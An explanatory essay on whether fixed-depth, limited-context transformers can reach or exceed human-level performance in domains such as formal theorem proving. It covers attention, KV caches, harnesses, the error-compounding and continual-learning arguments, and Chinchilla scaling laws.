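# Can Transformers with Limited Context Reach or Exceed Human-Level Intelligence in Particular Domains?

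## How a transformer works, and what "human level in a domain" can mean

A transformer is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. Training tunes the weights on examples. The transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Nearly all large language models now use it, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

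Some researchers expect the transformer's design to limit what it can do, because the number of layers stays the same however hard the problem is, the model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it keeps no memory of its own between sessions. Others expect larger models, more data and written-out reasoning to overcome these limits. Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. "The transformer" can mean the network alone or a whole system built around it, and "human level" can mean the level of an ordinary professional or of the best mathematician alive.

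### One sentence through a small model

In the unfinished sentence "The road to the villages", the next word should be "is", not "are", because the subject is "road", so the model has to bring information from the second word to the fifth. The model in this example has six layers and represents each token with 512 numbers, like the standard version that Vaswani and colleagues built. Their translation system had two stacks, an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that language models have since moved to the decoder alone, so the example uses only a decoder.

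A tokenizer first splits the text into five tokens (a real system might split "villages" in two). Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the 2017 English–German model. For each token, the model looks up a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence.

Each layer then does two things, and the first is attention. From every token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, which represents the information that would be useful at that position, a key, which represents the information that the position has to offer, and a value, which is the information itself. To update position *i*, the layer compares its query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*, and takes a weighted average of the values:

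$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the exponentials (the "softmax" function) turn the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. Suppose the scores for "villages" are 2 for "road", 1 for "villages" itself and 0 for each of the other three words. The weights are then 0.564 for "road", 0.207 for "villages" and 0.076 for each of the other words, so "road" gets more than half of the total weight. The small model runs eight such comparisons, or heads, in parallel in every layer. Each head has its own learned matrices and keys of 64 numbers, so one can pick up the grammatical subject while another picks up something else.

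The second part of the layer, the feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 numbers again. Only attention moves information between tokens. Each part adds its result to its input vector, so earlier information can reach the top layer.

After the sixth layer, the model converts the vector at "villages" into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. If training has gone well, "is" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on all six tokens to get the seventh. Each run is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes many of them, one after another.

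### Fixed depth, and the recurrent alternative

In the forward pass above, information went through twelve processing steps, one attention step and one feed-forward step in each of six layers. A text of 5,000 tokens would also go through twelve steps. It would need far more arithmetic, because attention compares every token with every earlier one and the number of comparisons per layer grows with the square of the length, but those comparisons happen in parallel. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, call this unchanging number of steps a fixed sequential depth, which limits how many successive computations the model can perform in a single pass.

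A recurrent network, the dominant design for language before 2017, instead carries an internal state and updates it at each token. The new state $h_t$ is a function of the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the current input. Processing 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 successive updates, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

Vaswani and colleagues gave three reasons for abandoning recurrence. First, a recurrent network cannot process the positions of a training text in parallel, because each state depends on the one before it, and this makes training slow. Second, information from the first word must survive every update on the way to the last, whereas attention connects any two positions in one step, and short paths are easier to learn. Third, an attention layer needs less arithmetic than a recurrent one when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, which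 was usually true of the sentences in machine translation. They trained their standard model in only 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. The faster design has a fixed depth, but designers can recover some of the depth that recurrence provided. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026), for example, proposes layers in which later positions read keys and values from vectors that have already passed through the same layer, so that chains of computation can grow longer from one position to the next. Researchers use circuit complexity, the study of what networks of logic gates can compute, to determine which problems a fixed number of steps rules out.

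### What the model keeps, and for how long

When "is" joins the sentence, the keys and values of the five earlier tokens do not change, because each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. In the small model, the cache holds 6,144 numbers per token (a key and a value of 512 numbers each in each of six layers). Real models need much more. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, needs about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens, according to *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025). At that rate, a million tokens would take roughly 500 GiB. This is one reason newer designs share keys and values between heads or, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes, cache one compressed vector per token.

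The cache only weakly resembles a recurrent state. It grows by one entry per token, and the model never revises an old entry. If the software deleted the cache and rebuilt it from the same text, the model would continue just as before, apart from rounding differences. The cache saves time but adds no steps to the path.

The context window limits how much text a model can take in. OpenAI's *Conversation state* defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for the company's flagship model, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Current Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the count in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Anthropic's *Context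 windows* warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect called "context rot". Theorists usually let the input grow without bound, as Kolaitis and Sengupta do, so the transformers in their theorems can be rather different from the models described in product documentation.

In ordinary use, a transformer retains nothing from a session after it ends, because its weights don't change and its cache is only a by-product of the text. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so the software has to supply the earlier turns again to continue a conversation. A chat product that seems to remember its user has saved text outside the model. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts the note before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Memory tool* extends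 the idea to a directory of files that the model can create, read, change and delete across sessions. When a single long conversation nearly fills the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the history. The summary can omit details.

### Three readings of "the transformer"

The title question can therefore be read in three ways, depending on what "transformer" means. On the single-pass reading, it means one forward pass, with nothing written down before the answer. On the written-reasoning reading, it means a model that produces a chain of thought, intermediate steps that it writes out and reads back, all within one context window. On the harness reading, it means a model inside a harness, the software that runs it repeatedly, gives it tools and outside memory, and selects its next input.

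A toy task shows how much the answers can differ. Five numbered cups stand in a row. Given a long list of instructions, each of which swaps two cups, the task is to work out which cup ends up on the left. A careful person with pencil and paper can do this for a list of any length.

In a single pass, the model must name the cup as soon as it has read the list, using the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten thousand. There are strong theoretical reasons, though not a complete proof, to expect it to fail once the list is long enough. Written reasoning makes the task easy because the model can write down the new order after each swap. However, if each new order takes ten tokens, GPT-6 Astra will reach its limit of 128,000 output tokens after 12,800 swaps. A harness can get past this limit by giving the model a thousand swaps at a time, saving the order to a file after each batch, and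 starting a fresh session from there. With a list of 50,000 swaps, the model would therefore very probably fail in a single pass and would run out of tokens in one written answer, but it would succeed with the harness if it made few enough mistakes.

That proviso matters because if one swap in 10,000 goes wrong, a run of 12,800 swaps has only about a 28 per cent chance of being faultless. A harness can run each batch several times and compare the results. It might also let the model write a short program that does the swapping, though it is then debatable how much of the credit belongs to the transformer.

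Measurements on real models show the same gap, though less neatly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates "time horizons" for models that answer without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This horizon takes about twice as long to double as the one Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. Redwood explains this by saying that most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning inside a single pass. The two trends were measured on different kinds of task, so the comparison is loose.

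Models can also do more in a single pass than they used to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, close to the 30 minutes that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for mathematics alone. The same forecasters, using data up to April 2026, had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their new figure is rough because Astra is near the top of what their test suite can measure, but even their low estimate of 8 minutes is ahead of that forecast.

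A result on one reading of the question does not settle it on another. For example, a harness may succeed at a task that a theorem proves impossible in a single pass, without contradicting the theorem. What a model can do without a harness also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. Anthropic's engineers had added context resets to counter a tendency specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit.

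### Senses of "human level"

The human side of the comparison is just as hard to define. In an earlier measurement of models' mathematical ability without written reasoning, Redwood Research used the median participant in the AIME, an invitational contest for strong American school students, as its human baseline. It had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long such a person would need for each problem. That person is far better at contest problems than most adults but is not a research mathematician, so whether matching them counts as "human level in mathematics" depends on which people we use for comparison.

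"Human level" in a domain has at least four senses. The mildest is the level of the median professional, who in mathematics is roughly someone with a doctorate who proves modest new results in one speciality. A much stricter sense is the level of the best individual in the field. Stricter still is the level of the best team with unlimited time. For example, about a hundred mathematicians spent decades on the classification of finite simple groups, and no single person could have matched them.

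The remaining sense of "human level" is equal results at equal cost. At OpenAI's list prices, one request to GPT-6 Astra that fills the whole window costs about $28 ($18.44 for 922,000 tokens of input and $9.60 for 128,000 tokens of output, without discounts for cached text), which is much less than a day of a professional's time. A harness that makes a thousand such requests on one problem spends $28,000, enough to hire a mathematician for some months. A system might therefore get better results than any individual but still be worse value for money than an ordinary professional.

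In the following sections, a system reaches human level in a domain if it matches the results of the median professional, and exceeds human level if it does better than the best individual. Comparisons that involve a team or take cost into account are labeled. The humans keep their normal aids, such as paper, libraries, software and colleagues. A clerk without pencil and paper would also lose track of the cups, so the harness reading is the natural counterpart to a working professional.

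### Formal proof and Lean

These definitions can be applied to mathematical proof. An informal proof is an argument in ordinary language and symbols, meant to convince trained readers, that leaves out steps they can fill in. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, one might write: let *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*; then *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*), which is even.

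A formal proof expresses the same argument in a language with exact rules, so that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. The most widely used one is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Here is the same theorem in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib
example (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  exact Even.add ha hb
```

The top line loads Mathlib, the main community library of definitions and proofs for Lean. The middle line states that the sum of two natural numbers *a* and *b* is even, given the assumptions *ha* and *hb* that each number is even. The last line proves this by applying `Even.add`, a lemma from Mathlib, to the two assumptions. If someone changed the conclusion to `Odd (a + b)` and left the proof alone, Lean would report an error, however plausible the text looked.

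Lean's guarantee covers only the statement as written in the code, so a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended theorem. Lean also doesn't measure whether a result is worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting.

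Within those limits, theorem proving is a good test case for the title question. Serious proofs need long chains of dependent steps, where fixed depth and a finite window should limit a transformer most. But a proof checker such as Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so the model can try again, whereas in the cup task a single unnoticed mistake spoiled everything after it.

The library matters too, because once a lemma is in Mathlib, nobody has to keep it in mind or prove it again. Human mathematicians rely on this heavily. At a June 2025 workshop with 57 early-career researchers, participants helped complete a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. They worked from a "blueprint", a map of all the intermediate statements and how they depend on one another, so each person could work on one piece without keeping track of the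 rest. A model with a limited context window can work from the same kind of blueprint.

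## The case that the architecture sets a ceiling

People who expect a ceiling attribute it to the fixed number of layers, the generation of text one token at a time, or the fact that the weights stop changing when training ends. Some of their arguments predate the practice of letting models write out their reasoning, so a premise that held for GPT-3 in 2020 may hold today only for a model that must answer in a single pass.

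### Insights that depend on earlier insights

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, asked whether a scaled-up transformer could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual work that people do. His doubts amount to this argument:

1. People understand and invent things by searching through mental models of how the world might work, and a longer search finds better models.
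2. A transformer can imitate this search, but only for as many steps as its layers allow.
3. Some problems need hundreds of insights, many of which make sense only to someone who already has the earlier ones, so a network cannot find them all in parallel.
4. Nobody can build far on an insight before it enters permanent memory. A transformer's permanent memory is its weights, which change only in training and need many examples to absorb a new concept.
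5. Therefore even a very large transformer may get no more than a few steps beyond the concepts in its training data.

Byrnes illustrated the search with a homework theorem. Working forwards is fairly simple, since a student can try a step, such as differentiating both sides, and see what happens. Working backwards from the theorem to the right first step is much harder, because a network that could do this immediately for any theorem would have to learn something almost arbitrarily complex. A student avoids this problem by trying one approach after another.

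Replying to a reader, Byrnes gave the invention of a new gadget as an example of a task that needs dependent insights. Understanding and optimising the gadget might take 500 insights into how its components relate, how it behaves in different operating regimes and where the edge cases are. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but Byrnes didn't know how many layers one insight requires, so he claimed only that some limit exists. He also acknowledged that the argument might fail if the network had recurrence.

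That is a large concession, because written reasoning gives the model a kind of recurrence. The model writes down one insight, reads it back and can use all its layers again to look for the next. The number of layers therefore limits the size of each step but not the number of steps.

This reply is less effective against the claim about weights. Byrnes accepted that a model can adapt quickly to a text while reading it, but he expected this to take the model only a couple of steps beyond familiar ideas. He suggested a remedy in which a person spots a glimmer of insight in the model's output, writes 20 example paragraphs that rely on it, trains the model on them and repeats the process. In mathematics, a proof checker could do much of that person's work.

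Byrnes published all this with "very low confidence". In 2023 he added a notice that readers should not assume he still agrees with all or even most of it.

### Depth, and what later tokens can read

Five years later, Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, argued from depth again, this time with written reasoning in view. The post was a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Lunt's argument runs as follows:

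1. Scientific breakthroughs and good jokes come from "deep thinking", in which the unconscious mind explores many paths and backs out of the bad ones.
2. For each token, a transformer can take only as many successive steps as it has layers. GPT-3 is 96 layers deep but 49,152 units wide at its widest point.
3. After each token the model loses its intermediate results, and only the chosen word remains.
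4. Therefore language models will plateau until a different architecture replaces them.

One of Lunt's examples is the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, the rule takes 111 steps to reach 1. A model with 96 layers might complete "23 + 15 =" in one pass, but Lunt expects it to fail to give the number of Collatz steps unless it has memorised the answer. The threshold isn't exactly 96 steps, since a layer doesn't correspond to one step of arithmetic. To show why written reasoning doesn't help enough, Lunt compares the model to a person who can think for ten seconds before writing each word, and who then forgets everything except the words written so far.

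In the comments, readers corrected the comparison. When the model processes a new token, each layer can use what the layer below computed for every earlier token, because the key-value cache stores that information. If the model worked out at layer 40, while processing an early token, that a passage was about politics, it can use this from layer 41 upwards for all later tokens. Lunt then narrowed the claim, saying that the model does not store the wide internal activations of the feed-forward part and may have to repeat some work. Another reader replied that this part is only a layer or two deep, so repeating its work takes little computation.

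The correction resolves the forgetting problem, but the depth limit remains because information from an earlier token always enters at a higher layer than the one that produced it. A result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it out as a token.

One commenter objected that brains are shallow too. People react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron needs about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so a reaction can involve at most 200 successive steps. Lunt answered that nobody does deep thinking in 200 milliseconds. That seems right, but it also weakens his own case, because a quick reaction corresponds to one forward pass, and an hour of human thought should be compared with a model that writes for thousands of passes.

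Kokotajlo agreed that the lack of recurrence probably holds models back. But he argued that a person who had trained for years to think through a text file would cope with the memory loss far better than the unprepared person in Lunt's example. The method might work despite being inefficient, as the first aeroplanes did. Lunt allowed that an extremely wide language model could become superintelligent, but said it would be exorbitantly expensive. They therefore disagree largely about cost, which would be a weaker ceiling than impossibility.

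### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued from reliability instead. His target is the autoregressive model, which chooses each token on the basis of the tokens before it, including its own. He put the argument in its best-known form in 2023:

1. Each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
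2. These errors are independent of one another.
3. An answer that has left the set never returns.
4. Therefore the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

which goes to zero as the answer gets longer.

Suppose the model makes one error per thousand tokens (*e* = 0.001) and a proof takes 10,000 tokens. The chance of a flawless proof is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. For an even chance, the model would need an error rate of about one in 14,000. In Twitter posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun grants that training can make *e* smaller but denies that it can remove the problem.

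The algebra is sound, so the dispute is about the assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Dropping this assumption doesn't necessarily help the models. In the post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, which sets out the argument before disputing it, a defender of LeCun gives the example of a model that is analysing a chess game and wrongly writes that a player has lost the queen. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model is now continuing a kind of text that wasn't in its training data. It continues as if the queen were gone, and further errors become more likely.

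The assumption that errors are permanent is more vulnerable. In the discussion of that post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that models often correct wrong answers they reach while reasoning in writing. The probability of error can therefore fall as a text grows. LeCun's defender replied that the probability of a model's text as human writing still shrinks by a factor of about exp(−τ*n*) over *n* tokens, where τ measures the mismatch per token. But a text can be very improbable as human writing and still be true, as another participant objected.

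Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests treating a language model as either on track or off track, with some chance of recovery at every step, instead of treating errors as permanent. Suppose the error rate is again 0.001 and an off-track model recovers with probability 0.01 per token. As the text gets longer, the chance of being on track levels off at 0.01/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent. To settle the matter by experiment, Miranda proposes checking whether this curve or the one for permanent errors better fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths. He has reported no results so far.

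A proof checker makes recovering from errors much easier. If the 10,000-token proof is divided into 100 steps of 100 tokens each, and the model still makes one error per thousand tokens, each step comes out right about 90 per cent of the time. If the checker catches every faulty step and the model may try each step up to five times, the whole proof succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time and uses about a tenth more tokens. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone has already found a good way to divide the proof into steps, which in hard mathematics may be most of the work.

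Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the formula from another side. They argue that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context and that the other tokens become nearly error-free as context accumulates. With *k* key tokens, the chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates of the key tokens and the rest.

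Concentrating the errors on key tokens doesn't by itself make a flawless text more likely. If the same ten expected errors in 10,000 tokens all fall on 900 key tokens, the chance of a flawless text is still about 0.00004. The predicted improvement depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text and may even stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark. They have firmer evidence that errors vary between attempts. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Voting doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because then every attempt fails in the same way.

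The type of text should also matter. A theorem in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that, under the paper's assumptions, reliability must decline exponentially if every token depends appreciably on all the earlier ones. If tokens depend only on their neighbourhood, reliability falls by at most a constant factor per unit of length. The paper presents this as a formal version of the intuition that code withstands errors better than poetry. A constant factor per unit of length can still compound into an exponential decline, so local structure may slow the loss without stopping it.

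*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the existing arguments, including the one about snowballing errors, capture only part of the concern that next-token predictors cannot plan. A model may fail because it makes mistakes while carrying out a good plan or because it never learned to plan, and a low error rate per token fixes only the first problem.

At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun called language models a dead end on the path to general intelligence because they don't understand the physical world, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. He also said they were strong "in domains where language supports reasoning", such as code, mathematics and law. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models are becoming really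 good at writing code but will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all". He sounded slightly milder by June, when he said in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) that better language models could be one path, though a slow one, and that new paradigms were needed. His startup, AMI Labs, builds "world models" that learn to predict the consequences of actions.

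So LeCun's present position implies a ceiling on general intelligence, but it is compatible with human-level performance in mathematics and arguably gives reason to expect it.

### Learning on the job

Byrnes's point about weights has returned as the argument from missing continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience after training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made it in an essay in June 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed the same gap that October, in an interview with Patel, among the reasons why he thought AGI was about a decade away. In outline:

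1. People become valuable at work over months, by picking up context and learning from small failures.
2. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so a lesson from one session reaches the next only if software saves it as text.
3. Written notes cannot carry most of what practice teaches.
4. Therefore a model remains at the level it had on its first day, however high that was.

Patel's illustration is a saxophone class in which nobody would learn to play, because each student gets one attempt and then leaves, and the next student has to play well from written notes on what went wrong.

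The argument depends heavily on the claim about notes, which is probably truer in some fields than in others. Knowing how to play an instrument is extremely hard to put into writing. Formal mathematics is near the opposite extreme, because a newcomer can use a lemma from a library just as well as the person who proved it, although a sense of which lemma to try next is harder to write down. The argument is also only partly about architecture, since the transformer's design allows engineers to update the weights between sessions, or even during one. The difficulty is making the model learn from a few experiences without damaging what it already knows.

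### What the arguments predict for theorem proving

If Byrnes was right about layers, a model that must produce a proof without intermediate work should do well on short or familiar theorems and fail on long ones, and written reasoning or search should help a lot. His claim about weights leads to the riskier prediction that provers should be good at recombining known lemmas but poor at inventing a definition and building a theory on it, unless they train on their own discoveries along the way. A model with fixed weights that built such a theory over hundreds of lemmas that build on one another would be strong evidence against that claim.

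Lunt has argued in advance that olympiad medals show little. He says the problems require no deep thinking from a model that has seen millions of similar ones, since some school students can solve them in a few hours. He considers new research the real test, and predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident".

LeCun's formula predicts that, without a checker, the success rate will fall exponentially with the length of the proof. With a checker, the rate should fall much more gently, and longer proofs should mainly require more attempts. The argument from continual learning instead predicts that a system will progress as far as its library and notes allow, but will not develop the judgement that a mathematician gains from years on one problem.

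OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, already bears on some of these predictions. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the system used about 130 billion output tokens and checked its proof in Lean. Even at one error per billion tokens, we would expect that much text to contain mistakes, so the process must have tolerated or repaired them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach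 to mathematics does not add up* (2026). If Hansen is right, Lunt's prediction about breakthroughs will probably fail more than a year before its date, but the result does not affect his claim about what a model can do in a single pass.

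## The case that scale and data remove the ceiling

People who expect scale to overcome these limits usually accept that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a limited context window. But they think such a network can become good enough at most intellectual work if it is large enough and has learned from enough data.

The case that scale and data remove the ceiling combines three claims that need separate support. Many measurements support the first, that larger models predict text better. The second, that better prediction requires real competence, rests partly on philosophical argument. Anyone who thinks a single forward pass could be enough must also defend a third, that training can compress long computations into a few layers. The best evidence for it comes from chess.

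### The record of general methods

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what good players understand. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, built-in knowledge helped for a while, then progress flattened. The breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning, which cheaper computation made possible.

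Sutton's argument generalises from four fields, and it favours general methods rather than any particular architecture. A transformer fits the pattern because it has little built-in knowledge of language, but a better general method could displace it. Sutton credits search as much as learning, so his examples support a model that can search, by writing out its reasoning or working in a harness, at least as strongly as one that answers in a single pass.

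Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, applied similar thinking to language models soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters (weights), 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains from size to fade at around 100 billion parameters, but they did not. GPT-3 could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the training tasks. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which size matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

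### How prediction improves with size and data

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A lower loss means better prediction.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

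$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The middle term is the penalty for the network's limited size, and the last term is the penalty for the limited amount of training text. *A* and *B* set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

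The team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's size penalty is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data penalty is 0.163. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about as much training computation but split it differently between model size and training data.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
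|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14.4 per cent for the correct next token, against 13.6 per cent for Gopher. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

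The formula sets no limit on improvement other than *E*, but it does imply that progress requires large increases in computation. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its tokens needs a hundred times the computation. Its predicted loss is 1.81, which halves Chinchilla's distance from the ideal predictor. Halving that distance again would take about another hundredfold increase in computation.

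### What remains of the law in 2026

Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a team with ten times the computation would make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change alone was equivalent to having 1.75 times the computation for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times for one the size of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

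The usual summary of the law is 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why one ratio can serve for very different budgets. The best ratio grows with computation *C* as

$$\frac{D_{\text{opt}}}{N_{\text{opt}}}\propto C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

and hardly moves if α and β are nearly equal. With the constants of 2022, it rises by about 25 per cent for every tenfold increase in computation.

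The law's ratio of data to model size minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model. Many developers therefore train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text than the law recommends. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports this practice among open models. The law still describes the trade-off between size and data, but it covers only the initial training on text, not the gains from written reasoning.

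### Running out of text

The obvious objection is that the supply of text is finite. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how many tokens larger models would need, and their methods gave very different results. For a trillion parameters, one method gave 26.5 trillion tokens and another 94.1 trillion. For ten trillion parameters, the estimates were 292 trillion and about 1,400 trillion. Chinchilla, a smaller model, already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times in training.

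Under this formula, a shortage of text would put a ceiling on performance. If only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens existed, the data penalty would stay at 0.163, and even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85. With ten times as much text, the limit would be 1.78. Training on the same text again helps, but less each time. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) presents a version of the law that replaces *N* and *D* with smaller effective values when unique data is scarce, because repeated tokens and surplus parameters both have diminishing value.

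One reply is that the constants are specific to current transformers and training methods. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years, thousands of times less text than Chinchilla was trained on, so human intelligence doesn't depend on trillions of words. But the comparison supports Byrnes's complaint that networks need too many examples to absorb a new concept, and it doesn't show how to build a model that learns as efficiently as a person.

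A more practical reply is that computers can produce training data. A proof checker can filter proofs that a model has written, and a chess engine can score as many positions as computing time allows. This works best where a program can evaluate the answers, so the objection that data will run out is weaker in formal mathematics than in a field like history.

### From prediction to competence

Lower loss would matter little if it reflected only a better grasp of spelling and style. Gwern argues that it can't stay that way, because a model soon exhausts the easy gains. The argument follows a model through training, measuring its error in bits per character:

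1. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5.
2. Learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words occur together to just under 3.
3. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. The remaining errors involve things like pronouns, consistency and cause and effect.
4. People reach about 0.7 bits, so a model that matched them would have to get right whatever they get right by understanding the text.

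The later gains are small in bits but make a large difference to meaning, which Gwern sums up as "the last bits are deepest". In one example, a woman called Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word. That is about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence, but any reader would notice the wrong pronoun.

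Limited room in a network may also explain why it would learn a real procedure instead of memorising answers. A table of some tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room than a general method for addition, so the network can rely on the table early in training. But no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet, and with enough examples, the general method takes up less room than a table would.

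Prediction can require more than human ability. Suppose a web page lists a very large number followed by its prime factors. The person who wrote the page could have started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model that predicts the factors from the number has to factor it, which is much harder. A model also has to predict the next line of a published proof, which may have taken its author months to find. Training on such text rewards a model for becoming better than the people who wrote it, but doesn't guarantee that the model can make these predictions in one pass.

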